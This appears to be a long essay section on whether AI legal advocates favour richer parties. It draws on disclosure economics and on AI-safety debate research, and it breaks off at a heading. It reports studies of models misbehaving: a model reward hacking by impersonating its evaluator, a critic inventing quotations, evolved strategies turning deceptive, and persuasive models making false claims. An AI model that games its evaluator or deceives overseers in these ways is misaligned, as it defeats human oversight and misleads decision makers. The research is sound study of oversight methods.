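Some steps in a proceeding don't depend on how the parties compare. A tenant who files a valid answer on time avoids losing by default, however good the landlord's papers are. Suppose a tenant has a 40% chance of filing a valid answer and, once heard, a 30% chance of winning. The overall chance of winning is 12%. If a chatbot raises the chance of a valid answer to 90%, the overall chance rises to 27%, even if the landlord's lawyers have improved enough to keep the tenant's chance once heard at 30%. The landlord gains nothing similar at this stage, because its papers were already valid.

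The optimistic view is therefore strongest where poor parties now lose without a hearing. In a documents-only arbitration between two companies that both file competent submissions, that view depends much more on which company improves faster.

### Data that a chatbot doesn't have

Lawyers had similar hopes for earlier technology. In *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, Engstrom and Engstrom describe the claim that legal technology could help small firms fight better-funded opponents, lower lawyers' prices, and give people without lawyers more information and bargaining power. They accept that some tools may help both sides, but they expect legal technology overall to favour the "haves" in the near to medium term, because the most powerful tools depend on data that only repeat players have.

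They qualify their account most when discussing document-review software, which can help either side. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns to sort the rest at a fraction of the cost of reading them. In a typical lawsuit against a large company, most of the documents belong to the company. If the judge responds to the lower cost by letting the plaintiff request more documents, the plaintiff gets more evidence. If the judge keeps the old limits, the company keeps the savings and can hold out for a better settlement.

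They are gloomier about Colossus, a program that insurers use to value injury claims. An employee enters details of the injury, the treatment, who was at fault and even who the claimant's lawyer is, and the program recommends a settlement range. At the insurer Allstate, a McKinsey review found that payouts on claims valued with Colossus had fallen by around 20%. Some of the fall may have come from paying less on fraudulent claims, and a regulatory investigation of Allstate found no systemic underpayment. But claimants have no good way to check an offer, because settlements are mostly confidential and about half of the injury claims with a lawyer end before anyone files a lawsuit.

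A stronger language model wouldn't solve this problem. It could explain the law of negligence to someone with a broken leg and write a persuasive letter to the insurer, but it would lack data on what the insurer had paid thousands of other people with broken legs. Engstrom and Engstrom describe a similar tool, developed with Walmart, that predicts the outcome and cost of employment and slip-and-fall cases. It lets a company settle the strong claims and fight the weak ones, as Galanter's repeat players did with experience alone.

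David Engstrom is more hopeful. In *We should focus on—and invest in—AI that serves people without lawyers*, he writes that generative AI "holds real promise" for people who represent themselves. The two positions are compatible, because a chatbot can help a claimant who would otherwise have no help even if the insurer still knows much more about what the claim is worth.

Private data can also improve the models themselves. Harvey trained the open-weight model Kimi K3 further on synthetic data, public legal data and material from human experts. According to Harvey, the resulting model completed almost twice as many unseen tasks on its benchmark. Although anyone can download the original model, few can assemble the experts' material. Harvey's customers can buy the benefit, so the resulting inequality between parties depends on what Harvey charges.

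Expert evidence remains expensive because it still requires a human expert. If the contractor hires an engineer to inspect the wiring and testify that the extra work was part of the original job, a chatbot can help the subcontractor's owner find weak points in the engineer's report, but it can't visit the building and give evidence of its own.

### Knowing what to tell the model

The optimistic view also assumes that people without lawyers can use AI well. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that legal benchmarks can't establish this, because a lawyer has already selected and ordered the facts in every question. It describes an experiment in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts for a mock online court. The lay people were worse at reporting the relevant details, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the lay people's claims lower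 overall. AI could therefore help lay people a lot, provided it gets the facts.

A good human lawyer would ask the subcontractor's owner for any messages sent in the first week, but a model may guess instead. In one study that the paper cites, models filled in missing information with their own assumptions 41.1% of the time. Another found that training models to reason, which usually improves their answers, made them on average 24% worse at recognising when they shouldn't answer. If that pattern holds in legal work, better models could widen the gap.

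The paper's experiment gives this only weak support. It added typing errors or irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice law questions and found that accuracy generally fell. But the three models were small and dated, and few litigants write as badly as the worst versions, which had a typing error in every second word. The experiment also didn't test the more serious problem of a missing email, or let the models ask questions.

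People without legal training are also less able to notice when the answer is wrong. Markovic (2025), in *Equal Justice and Generative AI*, proposes training "justice tech workers" to help unrepresented people use AI responsibly, and requiring reasonable checks of facts and legal authorities in the courts where such people commonly appear. He expects that without these reforms AI will entrench existing inequalities. Bibas also favours combining human and machine help, with volunteer lawyers guiding the software where possible. The human help would account for nearly all of the cost, since one hour of a lawyer's time at $200 costs as much as about 1,700 attempts at a legal task with Muse Ember.

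## The case that opposing arguments protect the merits

Supporters of adversarial hearings argue that when each side can answer the other, a party doesn't have to write as well as its opponent, as long as it can show the evaluator where its opponent is wrong. They therefore doubt that the better-argued side tends to win such hearings, an assumption shared by predictions that AI will widen the gap between parties and predictions that it will narrow it.

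Suppose the contractor's winning draft states that the subcontractor sent nothing about extra cost in the first seven days. However well written that sentence is, the subcontractor can disprove it by attaching the email from day three. The arbitrator then only has to read one email, rather than search four years of correspondence or resist good prose.

Economists have worked out when this reasoning holds. AI researchers have based a method for supervising powerful models on the same idea, and several groups tested it in 2026.

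### Relying on interested parties

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the information is verifiable, so a party can hide a document but can't forge one.

They found that a shrewd, well-informed decision maker may not need competition. Suppose everyone knows that the contractor has a site diary recording how much of the extra work the subcontractor did. If the diary showed that the subcontractor did none, the contractor would produce it. The arbitrator can therefore infer from the contractor's silence that the subcontractor did at least some. But then a contractor whose diary showed only 10% would also produce it, to keep the arbitrator from assuming a larger share. The same reasoning applies at 20%, 30% and so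 on, until the arbitrator can conclude from silence that the subcontractor did all the work.

The arbitrator can reason this way only if they know that the diary exists and what the contractor would like it to show. Competition can make up for missing knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, full disclosure requires that at least one party want the truth known, whatever it is. Disputes over money usually meet this condition, because a fact that hurts one side helps the other. Even a naive arbitrator can then wait for the side that benefits from a fact to produce it.

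However, that side must have the fact and be able to prove it. The subcontractor's owner didn't upload some of the emails that mattered, and wanting the arbitrator to know about them doesn't help if nobody finds them. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

The result weakens further when parties can misreport what they know. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two fully informed parties with opposing interests who can misreport, but who lose more the further their reports are from the truth. In the outcomes Vaccari considers plausible, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. A decision maker who receives conflicting reports knows that at least one is false but can't always work out the truth, and so sometimes decides wrongly.

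In this model, a party never exaggerates so much that the cost exceeds what it would gain by winning. If winning is worth $30,000 and each $1,000 of exaggeration costs $500 in effort and reputational risk, the party will never exaggerate by more than $60,000. If AI halves the cost, the limit doubles to $120,000. Vaccari's decision maker allows for such differences by demanding more proof from some parties than from others, but only because the model assumes that everyone knows each party's costs. A real arbitrator seldom knows how much compute each side bought.

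Disclosing evidence can also cost money, for instance when lawyers have to sort and redact documents. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who can't lie but must pay to disclose what they know. In the model, adding another party can leave the decision maker worse off, even if the two parties want opposite outcomes.

Suppose the subcontractor has text messages that would raise the arbitrator's estimate of its chances from 40% to 55%, and that preparing them would cost $20,000. On a $180,000 claim, those 15 percentage points are worth $27,000, so the subcontractor submits the messages. Now suppose the contractor can submit evidence too. The subcontractor thinks its own case is good, so it expects the contractor to find little helpful evidence and the arbitrator to notice the lack of it. If that alone would raise the estimate to 48% on average, the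 messages would add only seven points, worth $12,600. That is less than they cost to prepare, so the subcontractor doesn't submit them, and the arbitrator may never see them.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs more than disclosing it, as when a court punishes concealment. Each party then discloses more when it expects the other to disclose more, so a duty to disclose can make opposing argument work better. Kartik and colleagues give both parties the same costs, so their model doesn't cover a rich party that can search and disclose more cheaply than a poor one.

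### Why pay two biased advocates

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how a decision maker should pay people to look for evidence. They argued that two advocates for opposite causes can gather more information than one neutral investigator, because it is hard to give the investigator a reason to search on both sides.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose it costs $1,000 to search for evidence favouring either side, and each search succeeds 60% of the time. If evidence turns up for one side only, that side wins outright. If it turns up for both sides or neither, the arbitrator splits the claim. Nobody can observe how hard anyone searched, so pay can depend only on the decision.

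A neutral investigator might get a bonus whenever one side wins outright, since that shows the investigator found something. But once the investigator has found evidence for the contractor, looking for evidence on the other side can only put the bonus at risk. A bonus for split decisions would be worse, because the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

Two advocates don't have this problem if each gets a fee only when its own side wins outright. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of the fee, which is the chance of finding evidence (60%) times the chance that the other advocate finds none (40%), while one who doesn't search has no chance. A fee of about $4,200 is enough to make searching worthwhile, so both advocates search and the arbitrator sees whatever there is to find on either side. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, likewise found that partisan agents cost less to hire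 than impartial ones.

The argument holds only if both advocates can afford the search. If the subcontractor doesn't have $1,000, the contractor's chance of winning outright rises from 24% to 60%, even though the facts are the same. The case for advocates may also be weaker when the investigator is an AI model. A court could instruct the model to search on both sides and then inspect the log, which would give the court much of the information that the bonus was a substitute for.

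### AI safety via debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied a similar idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to the problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They proposed that two equally capable models argue for different answers to a question while a weaker evaluator, human or AI, picks the winner. Training rewards the winning model. The method relies on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

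The evaluator can be weaker than the debaters because a debate can narrow a large disagreement to a small one. Suppose the contractor claims that the project records show no extra work, and the arbitrator can't read them all. The subcontractor replies that the claim relies on a summary that leaves out March. The contractor answers that nothing happened in March, and the subcontractor produces a timesheet from 14 March, so the arbitrator now has to check only one page.

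Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they require. An evaluator with limited time can settle problems in a class called NP by checking a short proof from one untrusted adviser. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same evaluator can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes the problem of working out who would win many board games under perfect play.

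"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time. The evaluator saw only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when the programs chose them.

### Stronger liars and hidden flaws

The proof assumes perfect play on both sides, but real debaters may differ in strength. If the debater defending the false answer is stronger, its opponent may not find the timesheet, or may not see why March matters. Even an honest debater might need an impractical amount of computation to play perfectly.

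Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this with "doubly-efficient" debate in 2023. Their protocols apply to questions that someone could answer by following a long but manageable series of steps. The honest debater carries out the steps, and the evaluator checks only the one in dispute. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the guarantee in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation, while a dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more. This is the closest theory comes to showing that the merits can still decide the outcome when one side has far more compute. But few legal disputes consist of steps that anyone could write down in advance. Whether the day-three email counts as notice, for example, is a matter of judgment.

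A dishonest debater can also make an argument whose flaw takes too much work to find. Suppose the contractor submits a spreadsheet with 4,000 entries to show that the subcontractor's delays cost it more than $180,000. The subcontractor's owner knows the total is absurd but can't say which entries are wrong, and every entry the arbitrator picks at random looks fine. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It undermines the premise that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining it, because the honest side can know the conclusion is false without being able to point to the mistake.

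The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to fix this. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and the prover can challenge those estimates. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If it believes that about one in 100 of the smaller claims is false, it can give each a 99% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, 100 such claims have only about a 37% chance of all being true, so an argument that depends on all of them doesn't establish its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that particular estimates were wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

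The protocol works only if small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. It also guarantees success only to an honest debater whose computing effort is comparable to its opponent's. It protects the subcontractor from a spreadsheet whose mistakes neither side can locate. If the contractor has a much stronger model and knows where the mistakes are, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### When an opponent helps the evaluator

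*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate moves evaluators with mistaken beliefs towards the truth. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The evaluators chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

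The study included 507 people in five conditions. Among those who read a debate about the statements they had to choose between, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the one-sided condition, where people could question a single model that argued for one statement, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, which could easily be chance. So hearing both sides helped people who knew little about the subject. But the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief, and the final accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

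AI evaluators gave mixed results. The table shows some of those that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Evaluator | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open-weight model, were statistically significant. Other tests planted a general belief in the model's instructions. When that belief was false, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%.

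Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the evaluator lacks. The relevant facts were probably in their AI evaluators' training data, so debate could add little. Arbitration involves private evidence, such as a subcontractor's emails, that is not in any model's training data, which is a reason not to apply the poor results to it directly. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, debaters could read a text hidden from the evaluator, and debate helped AI evaluators.

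Elasky and colleagues found a more precise condition. In their experiments, one model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike a party's lawyer, the critic could agree with the other side. The researchers tried five pairings of stronger and weaker models and compared each debate with a one-sided hearing in which only the proposer argued.

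They measured performance with the macro-F1 score, which averages how well the evaluator recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. In three pairings, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the evaluator stopped accepting wrong answers. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two.

In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the evaluator was alone, and the evaluator checked what the critic said. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the evaluator, and the evaluator mostly summarised the arguments. When OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model was the evaluator, it did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts in one-sided hearings, but in only 16–31% in debates. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern makes sense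 because an opponent that can't spot more errors than the evaluator has little to add.

If the same condition holds in court, opposing arguments may protect a poor party least when the party relies on a cheap model and the evaluator is capable. The landlord's subtler errors would go undetected, for example, if a tenant's chatbot found only the errors in the landlord's brief that the evaluator would have found anyway. The tenant would have been heard, and could still contribute facts that neither the landlord nor the evaluator would have mentioned.

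Adding more one-sided argument didn't close the gap with debate. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the programming problems by having two models, rather than one, argue independently for their answers.

### How many replies are enough

Elasky and colleagues found that later replies in a debate hardly mattered. In the pairings where debate helped, evaluators reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the opening arguments, and the critic's first message accounted for the entire gain.

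Replies can matter more when the evaluator is weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems. A smaller Gemini model, which they never updated, marked the answers. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model may learn to get high marks from its evaluator without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

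When the model argued unopposed, its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that imitated the evaluator. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers impersonated the evaluator in this way. A contractor that rehearses against an imitation of the arbitrator might learn similar tricks, because in both cases the advocate keeps whatever tactics the evaluator rewards.

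Adding a critic largely prevented this. The critic argued against each solution and was rewarded when the evaluator rejected it. It raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers for training. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on, whereas without a critic it declined.

Letting the first model answer the critic did not improve results further with the normal evaluator. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the evaluator by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this evaluator, the version with a reply did best, followed by the version with only a critique and then the version with no opponent. With the reply, accuracy under the weakened evaluator was almost the same as under the normal evaluator with a critique alone.

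More words are not always better, however. In early tests without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the evaluator favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to impose limits of up to 150 words. They believe that debaters trained without such limits will, by default, learn to exploit the evaluator. Courts also limit the length of briefs, but a very tight limit can stop a party from explaining a subtle mistake.

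### Tricks that survive an opponent

Opposing argument is supposed to expose bad arguments, but some clearly got through. With the weakened evaluator, Kenton and colleagues' critic often invented quotations from the solution it was criticising, and the evaluator tended to accept them. Anyone with the text can easily check a quotation, so this was a failure to check, like the one Elasky and colleagues saw. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made answers more accurate but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

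People are vulnerable too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories. Both sides had the same facts, but one accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four techniques: logical fallacies, professional jargon, extra length, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive. They applied each technique to the correct side and to the incorrect side.

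These techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The longer arguments contained an additional supporting reason, so their effect was not purely due to presentation.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a biased technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Spotting the technique may have protected them, but they may also have been better evaluators to begin with.

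Speaking order mattered even more. Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. No party has to pay for this advantage, and an evaluator can remove some of it by varying the order. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

The shift of 8.6 points is probably larger than it would be in a live debate, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if the change had moved at least one AI evaluator towards the biased side and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the fallacy or ask what the jargon meant, as a supporter of adversarial hearings would expect it to do. The experiment shows that an opponent's mere presence doesn't cancel out rhetoric,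 but it leaves open whether an opponent who answers the rhetoric can.

### Panels of evaluators

Several evaluators might correct one another's mistakes after hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues found that when groups of people voted after reading a debate, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Simple voting gave a similar improvement, from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion among the members after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

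Voting brought AI panels no significant gain, even when the researchers used seven evaluators instead of three. Asking three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, and they gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (26% vs. 18%).

Mixed panels did better. When seven evaluators used different models and personas, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers changed both together, so it is unclear which helped. Three copies of one model on a tribunal are likely to share the same blind spots, so an advocate who has learned to persuade one has probably learned to persuade all three.

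### What happens when the debaters are unequal

Most of these tests matched equal debaters. Carro and colleagues used the same model on both sides, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both parts, and Elasky and colleagues used the same model as proposer and critic in each pairing. Liu and colleagues made one side's rhetoric more manipulative but gave both sides the same facts. None of the experiments gave the side that was wrong a stronger model or more compute than its opponent, so they don't show that the merits still decide the outcome when resources are unequal.

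An unequal debate could leave the evaluator with fewer errors and still favour the richer side. Suppose the contractor and the subcontractor each make ten misleading points of equal weight. If neither replies, the points roughly cancel out. If instead the contractor's model exposes nine of the subcontractor's points and the subcontractor's model exposes five of the contractor's, only six of the twenty remain unexposed, but five of those favour the contractor.

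If better models raised these rates to 99% and 90%, an average of 0.1 misleading points would remain on the subcontractor's side and one on the contractor's. The contractor's advantage would fall from four points to about one, even though it still had the better model. On these assumptions, the subcontractor needs a model good enough to find nearly all the errors that matter, but it doesn't need to match the contractor's spending.

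## How much persuasion more compute and better models buy

If the subcontractor's model can find nearly all the errors that matter, the contractor may have little to gain from a better one. The size of the gain depends on how quickly arguments improve with more compute. A developer can use compute to train a larger model or to make an existing one more persuasive, and a party can use it while writing, for extra drafts or rehearsal. For the same amount of compute, these uses improve persuasiveness by quite different amounts.

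### Larger models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how compute and model quality affect persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part. Some had a conversation, nine minutes long on average, in which an AI model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after.

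The researchers used 17 base models. By outside estimates, training the largest, xAI's Grok-3, took about 64,000 times as much compute as training the smallest. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

The gain was similar, at 1.83 points, among open models that the researchers had given identical conversational training. Among models that companies had finished training in their own ways, it was only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), which are both thought to be much larger. So size helps when everything else is equal, but someone choosing between commercial products can't assume that the larger one is more persuasive.

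### What a logarithmic return means

This return is logarithmic, so each equal gain costs ten times as much as the one before. Suppose a model that cost $10 million to train shifts opinions by 8 points. At 1.59 points for every tenfold increase, a $100 million model would shift them by about 9.6 points, a $1 billion model by 11.2 and a $10 billion model by 12.8. The first of these gains costs an extra $90 million and the last an extra $9 billion. Doubling the budget at any stage adds about half a point.

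A party to a dispute doesn't pay the training bill, because the developer spreads it over millions of customers. But suppose, purely for illustration, that a party's own spending on a case followed the same curve, and that each point of persuasion added one percentage point to its chance of winning. Its lead would then depend only on the ratio between the two sides' spending:

lead in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(own spending / opponent's spending)

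Spending $10,000 against $1,000 would buy the same 1.59 points as spending $100 against $10.

The curve also implies a sensible spending limit. After a party has spent C dollars, the next dollar adds about 0.69/C points, so it pays for itself only until C reaches about 0.7% of the amount at stake, or roughly $1,240 for a $180,000 claim and $4 for a $600 deposit. Two companies fighting over the same $180,000 would both stop at $1,240, and neither would have an advantage.

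A landlord who could reuse the same preparation in a thousand deposit disputes would have $600,000 at stake, which would justify spending about $4,100. Against a tenant who spent $4, the landlord would lead by about 4.8 points. On these assumptions, a repeat player can outspend a one-shotter by a thousand to one and gain only a modest advantage, though it would have that advantage in every case.

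### Training and instructions aimed at persuasion

Post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training, can add more persuasiveness than a large increase in training compute. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though both were the same size. They estimate that a hundredfold increase in training compute would add 3.19 points.

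They also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they used it to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 possible replies, a method called best-of-n sampling.

This raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.32 points. On the curve for models with identical conversational training, an 18-fold increase in training compute would produce about the same gain. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, improved from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although it was far cheaper to run. But the method depended on data from tens of thousands of conversations, which an ordinary litigant doesn't have. A company that had argued thousands of cases before the same evaluator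 might have similar data.

Commercial models gained much less from the same procedure, about 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose between. A party using a leading commercial model may therefore gain little from extra drafts unless it asks for different lines of argument.

Better instructions, by contrast, require almost no extra compute. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added 0.43 points on average. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

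Many of those extra claims were wrong. When the March version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every persuasive advantage they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, with nearly 30% inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate across all conditions.

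The false claims don't seem to have made the arguments more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. That is mildly encouraging for adversarial proceedings, since an advocate may be able to drop the false claims and keep most of the effect. The participants also had no opposing advocate to help them. If six or seven of the 22 claims in the contractor's brief were false, the subcontractor would have six or seven chances to discredit it, but would have to check all 22 to find the false ones.

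Later findings only partly agree on which kind of training works. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no gain in persuasiveness from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate successful examples. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did find a gain in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. In their study, 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model without that fine-tuning.

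That comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to write persuasive texts. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments had no measurable benefit. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, though, which again suggests that a small model with the right training can beat a larger general-purpose one.

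Newer general-purpose models are probably more persuasive than older ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models from late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier research had found older models about as persuasive as the advertisements. The effect of instructing models to use information varied from model to model, which made the instruction less dependable than before. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI on nine controversial topics, in which more capable models were more persuasive and advanced reasoning models did especially well. Less persuasive models often hardened people's original views.

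These results are consistent with the weak effect of model size on persuasion among commercial models. Each new generation combines more compute with better post-training, so a buyer gets both without needing to know which one made the model more persuasive.

### Drafts, plans and evolving strategies

Even if both parties subscribe to the same model, the contractor can buy more work from it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two AI debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The evaluator couldn't read the story, but a tool showed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

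The researchers improved the debaters with best-of-n sampling, in which GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, picked the best of several drafts. They built 20 debaters from four models this way and had them debate each other. Some of the debaters also revised their drafts after criticism.

Debaters won more often as the number of drafts grew, but for GPT-4-Turbo the improvement stopped after 16. The 32-draft version also used a setting that made its output more random, which may have hidden a further gain. Revising after criticism helped less than choosing among more drafts, and the choice of model mattered more than either. If current models level off at a similar point, most of the contractor's two hundred drafts do not make its argument more persuasive.

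More persuasive debaters also made the evaluator more accurate, because skill helped the debater defending the right answer more than it helped its opponent. AI evaluators chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate between two copies of the strongest debater, compared with 48% when they guessed without help. For human evaluators, the figures were 88% and 60%.

In one-sided hearings, where a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy instead fell as advisers became more persuasive, because choosing among more drafts mostly helped those defending the wrong answer.

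The good results came from debates between equals. Khan and colleagues also matched unequal debaters, but they used those matches to rank the debaters and measured accuracy only when a debater faced a copy of itself. Their review of the human evaluators' mistakes gives some idea of how inequality might affect the results. When people picked the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. A subcontractor with a good case and a weak advocate could lose for the same reason.

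A party can also spend compute on planning. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) built a system called TreeDebater in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*. Before the debate, it works out likely attacks on each of its claims, then replies to those attacks, and so on. It rates each claim by the claim's own strength minus a share of the strength of the best reply.

Suppose the contractor could open by claiming that it received no notice in the first seven days. Its system scores this claim 9 out of 10, and scores the best reply, the email from day three, 8. The contractor could instead argue that the email lacked the details the contract requires. That claim scores 7, but the best reply to it scores 3. If the system subtracts half the reply's score from the claim's score, the first claim ends up with 5 and the second with 5.5, so the contractor leads with the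 second.

Wang and colleagues compared TreeDebater with an existing debating system running on the same model. Human listeners voted before and after each debate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 46% of 24 votes moved towards TreeDebater's side and 13% towards its opponent's. With DeepSeek-V3, 40% of 42 votes moved towards TreeDebater's side and 30% towards its opponent's. Both samples were tiny. In four of the seven DeepSeek topics, the same side of the question won whichever system argued for it, so planning made little difference where listeners already had a strong view.

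Using compute for planning appears to improve persuasion more than using the same amount for extra drafts. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) started with 35 short instructions to debaters, such as to use statistics or to invent data. They tested the instructions against each other in debates, and after each round they discarded the weaker half in each category and had a model write variations on the rest. After 20 generations, they compared the resulting strategies with the same number generated without competition, using an equal compute budget.

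The evolved strategies had an average Elo rating of 544, against 412 for the others, even though both sides used the same model and the same amount of compute. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The 132-point lead here corresponds to winning about 68% of the time, or a pairwise persuadability of 0.18.

In one run the researchers show in detail, strategies based on logic improved fastest, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The evaluator never saw the texts under discussion, which made it easier to deceive.

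An evolved strategy is a short piece of text, so it is easy to copy. A landlord could reuse one in every dispute, but a tenants' association could also pay for one search and give the result to every tenant for free.

### The gap between the advocates and the evaluator

How much better advocacy helps also depends on the evaluator's ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models of varying strength debate and evaluate questions with known answers. They used each model's Elo rating on a public chatbot leaderboard to measure its general ability, then estimated how well it did in each role.

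More capable debaters were no better at getting the evaluator to choose the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues expected this, because in a debate a better case for the wrong answer comes with a better case against it. More capable evaluators were better at choosing the right answer. Both results held on three of the four question sets, and on the fourth neither role improved much with capability. Each set had only 20 questions.

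If both parties upgrade to the same stronger model, the evaluator may be no easier to mislead than before. But the researchers estimate that an evaluator 400 points weaker than the debaters would succeed only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tribunal that used a small, cheap evaluator while the parties argued with the best models available could therefore decide little better than chance. By paying for a better evaluator, it might do more to get cases decided on their merits than the parties could by paying for better advocates. The estimate doesn't cover a rich party facing a poor one, because the gap it measures is between the evaluator and the debaters.

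### When the larger model has no advantage

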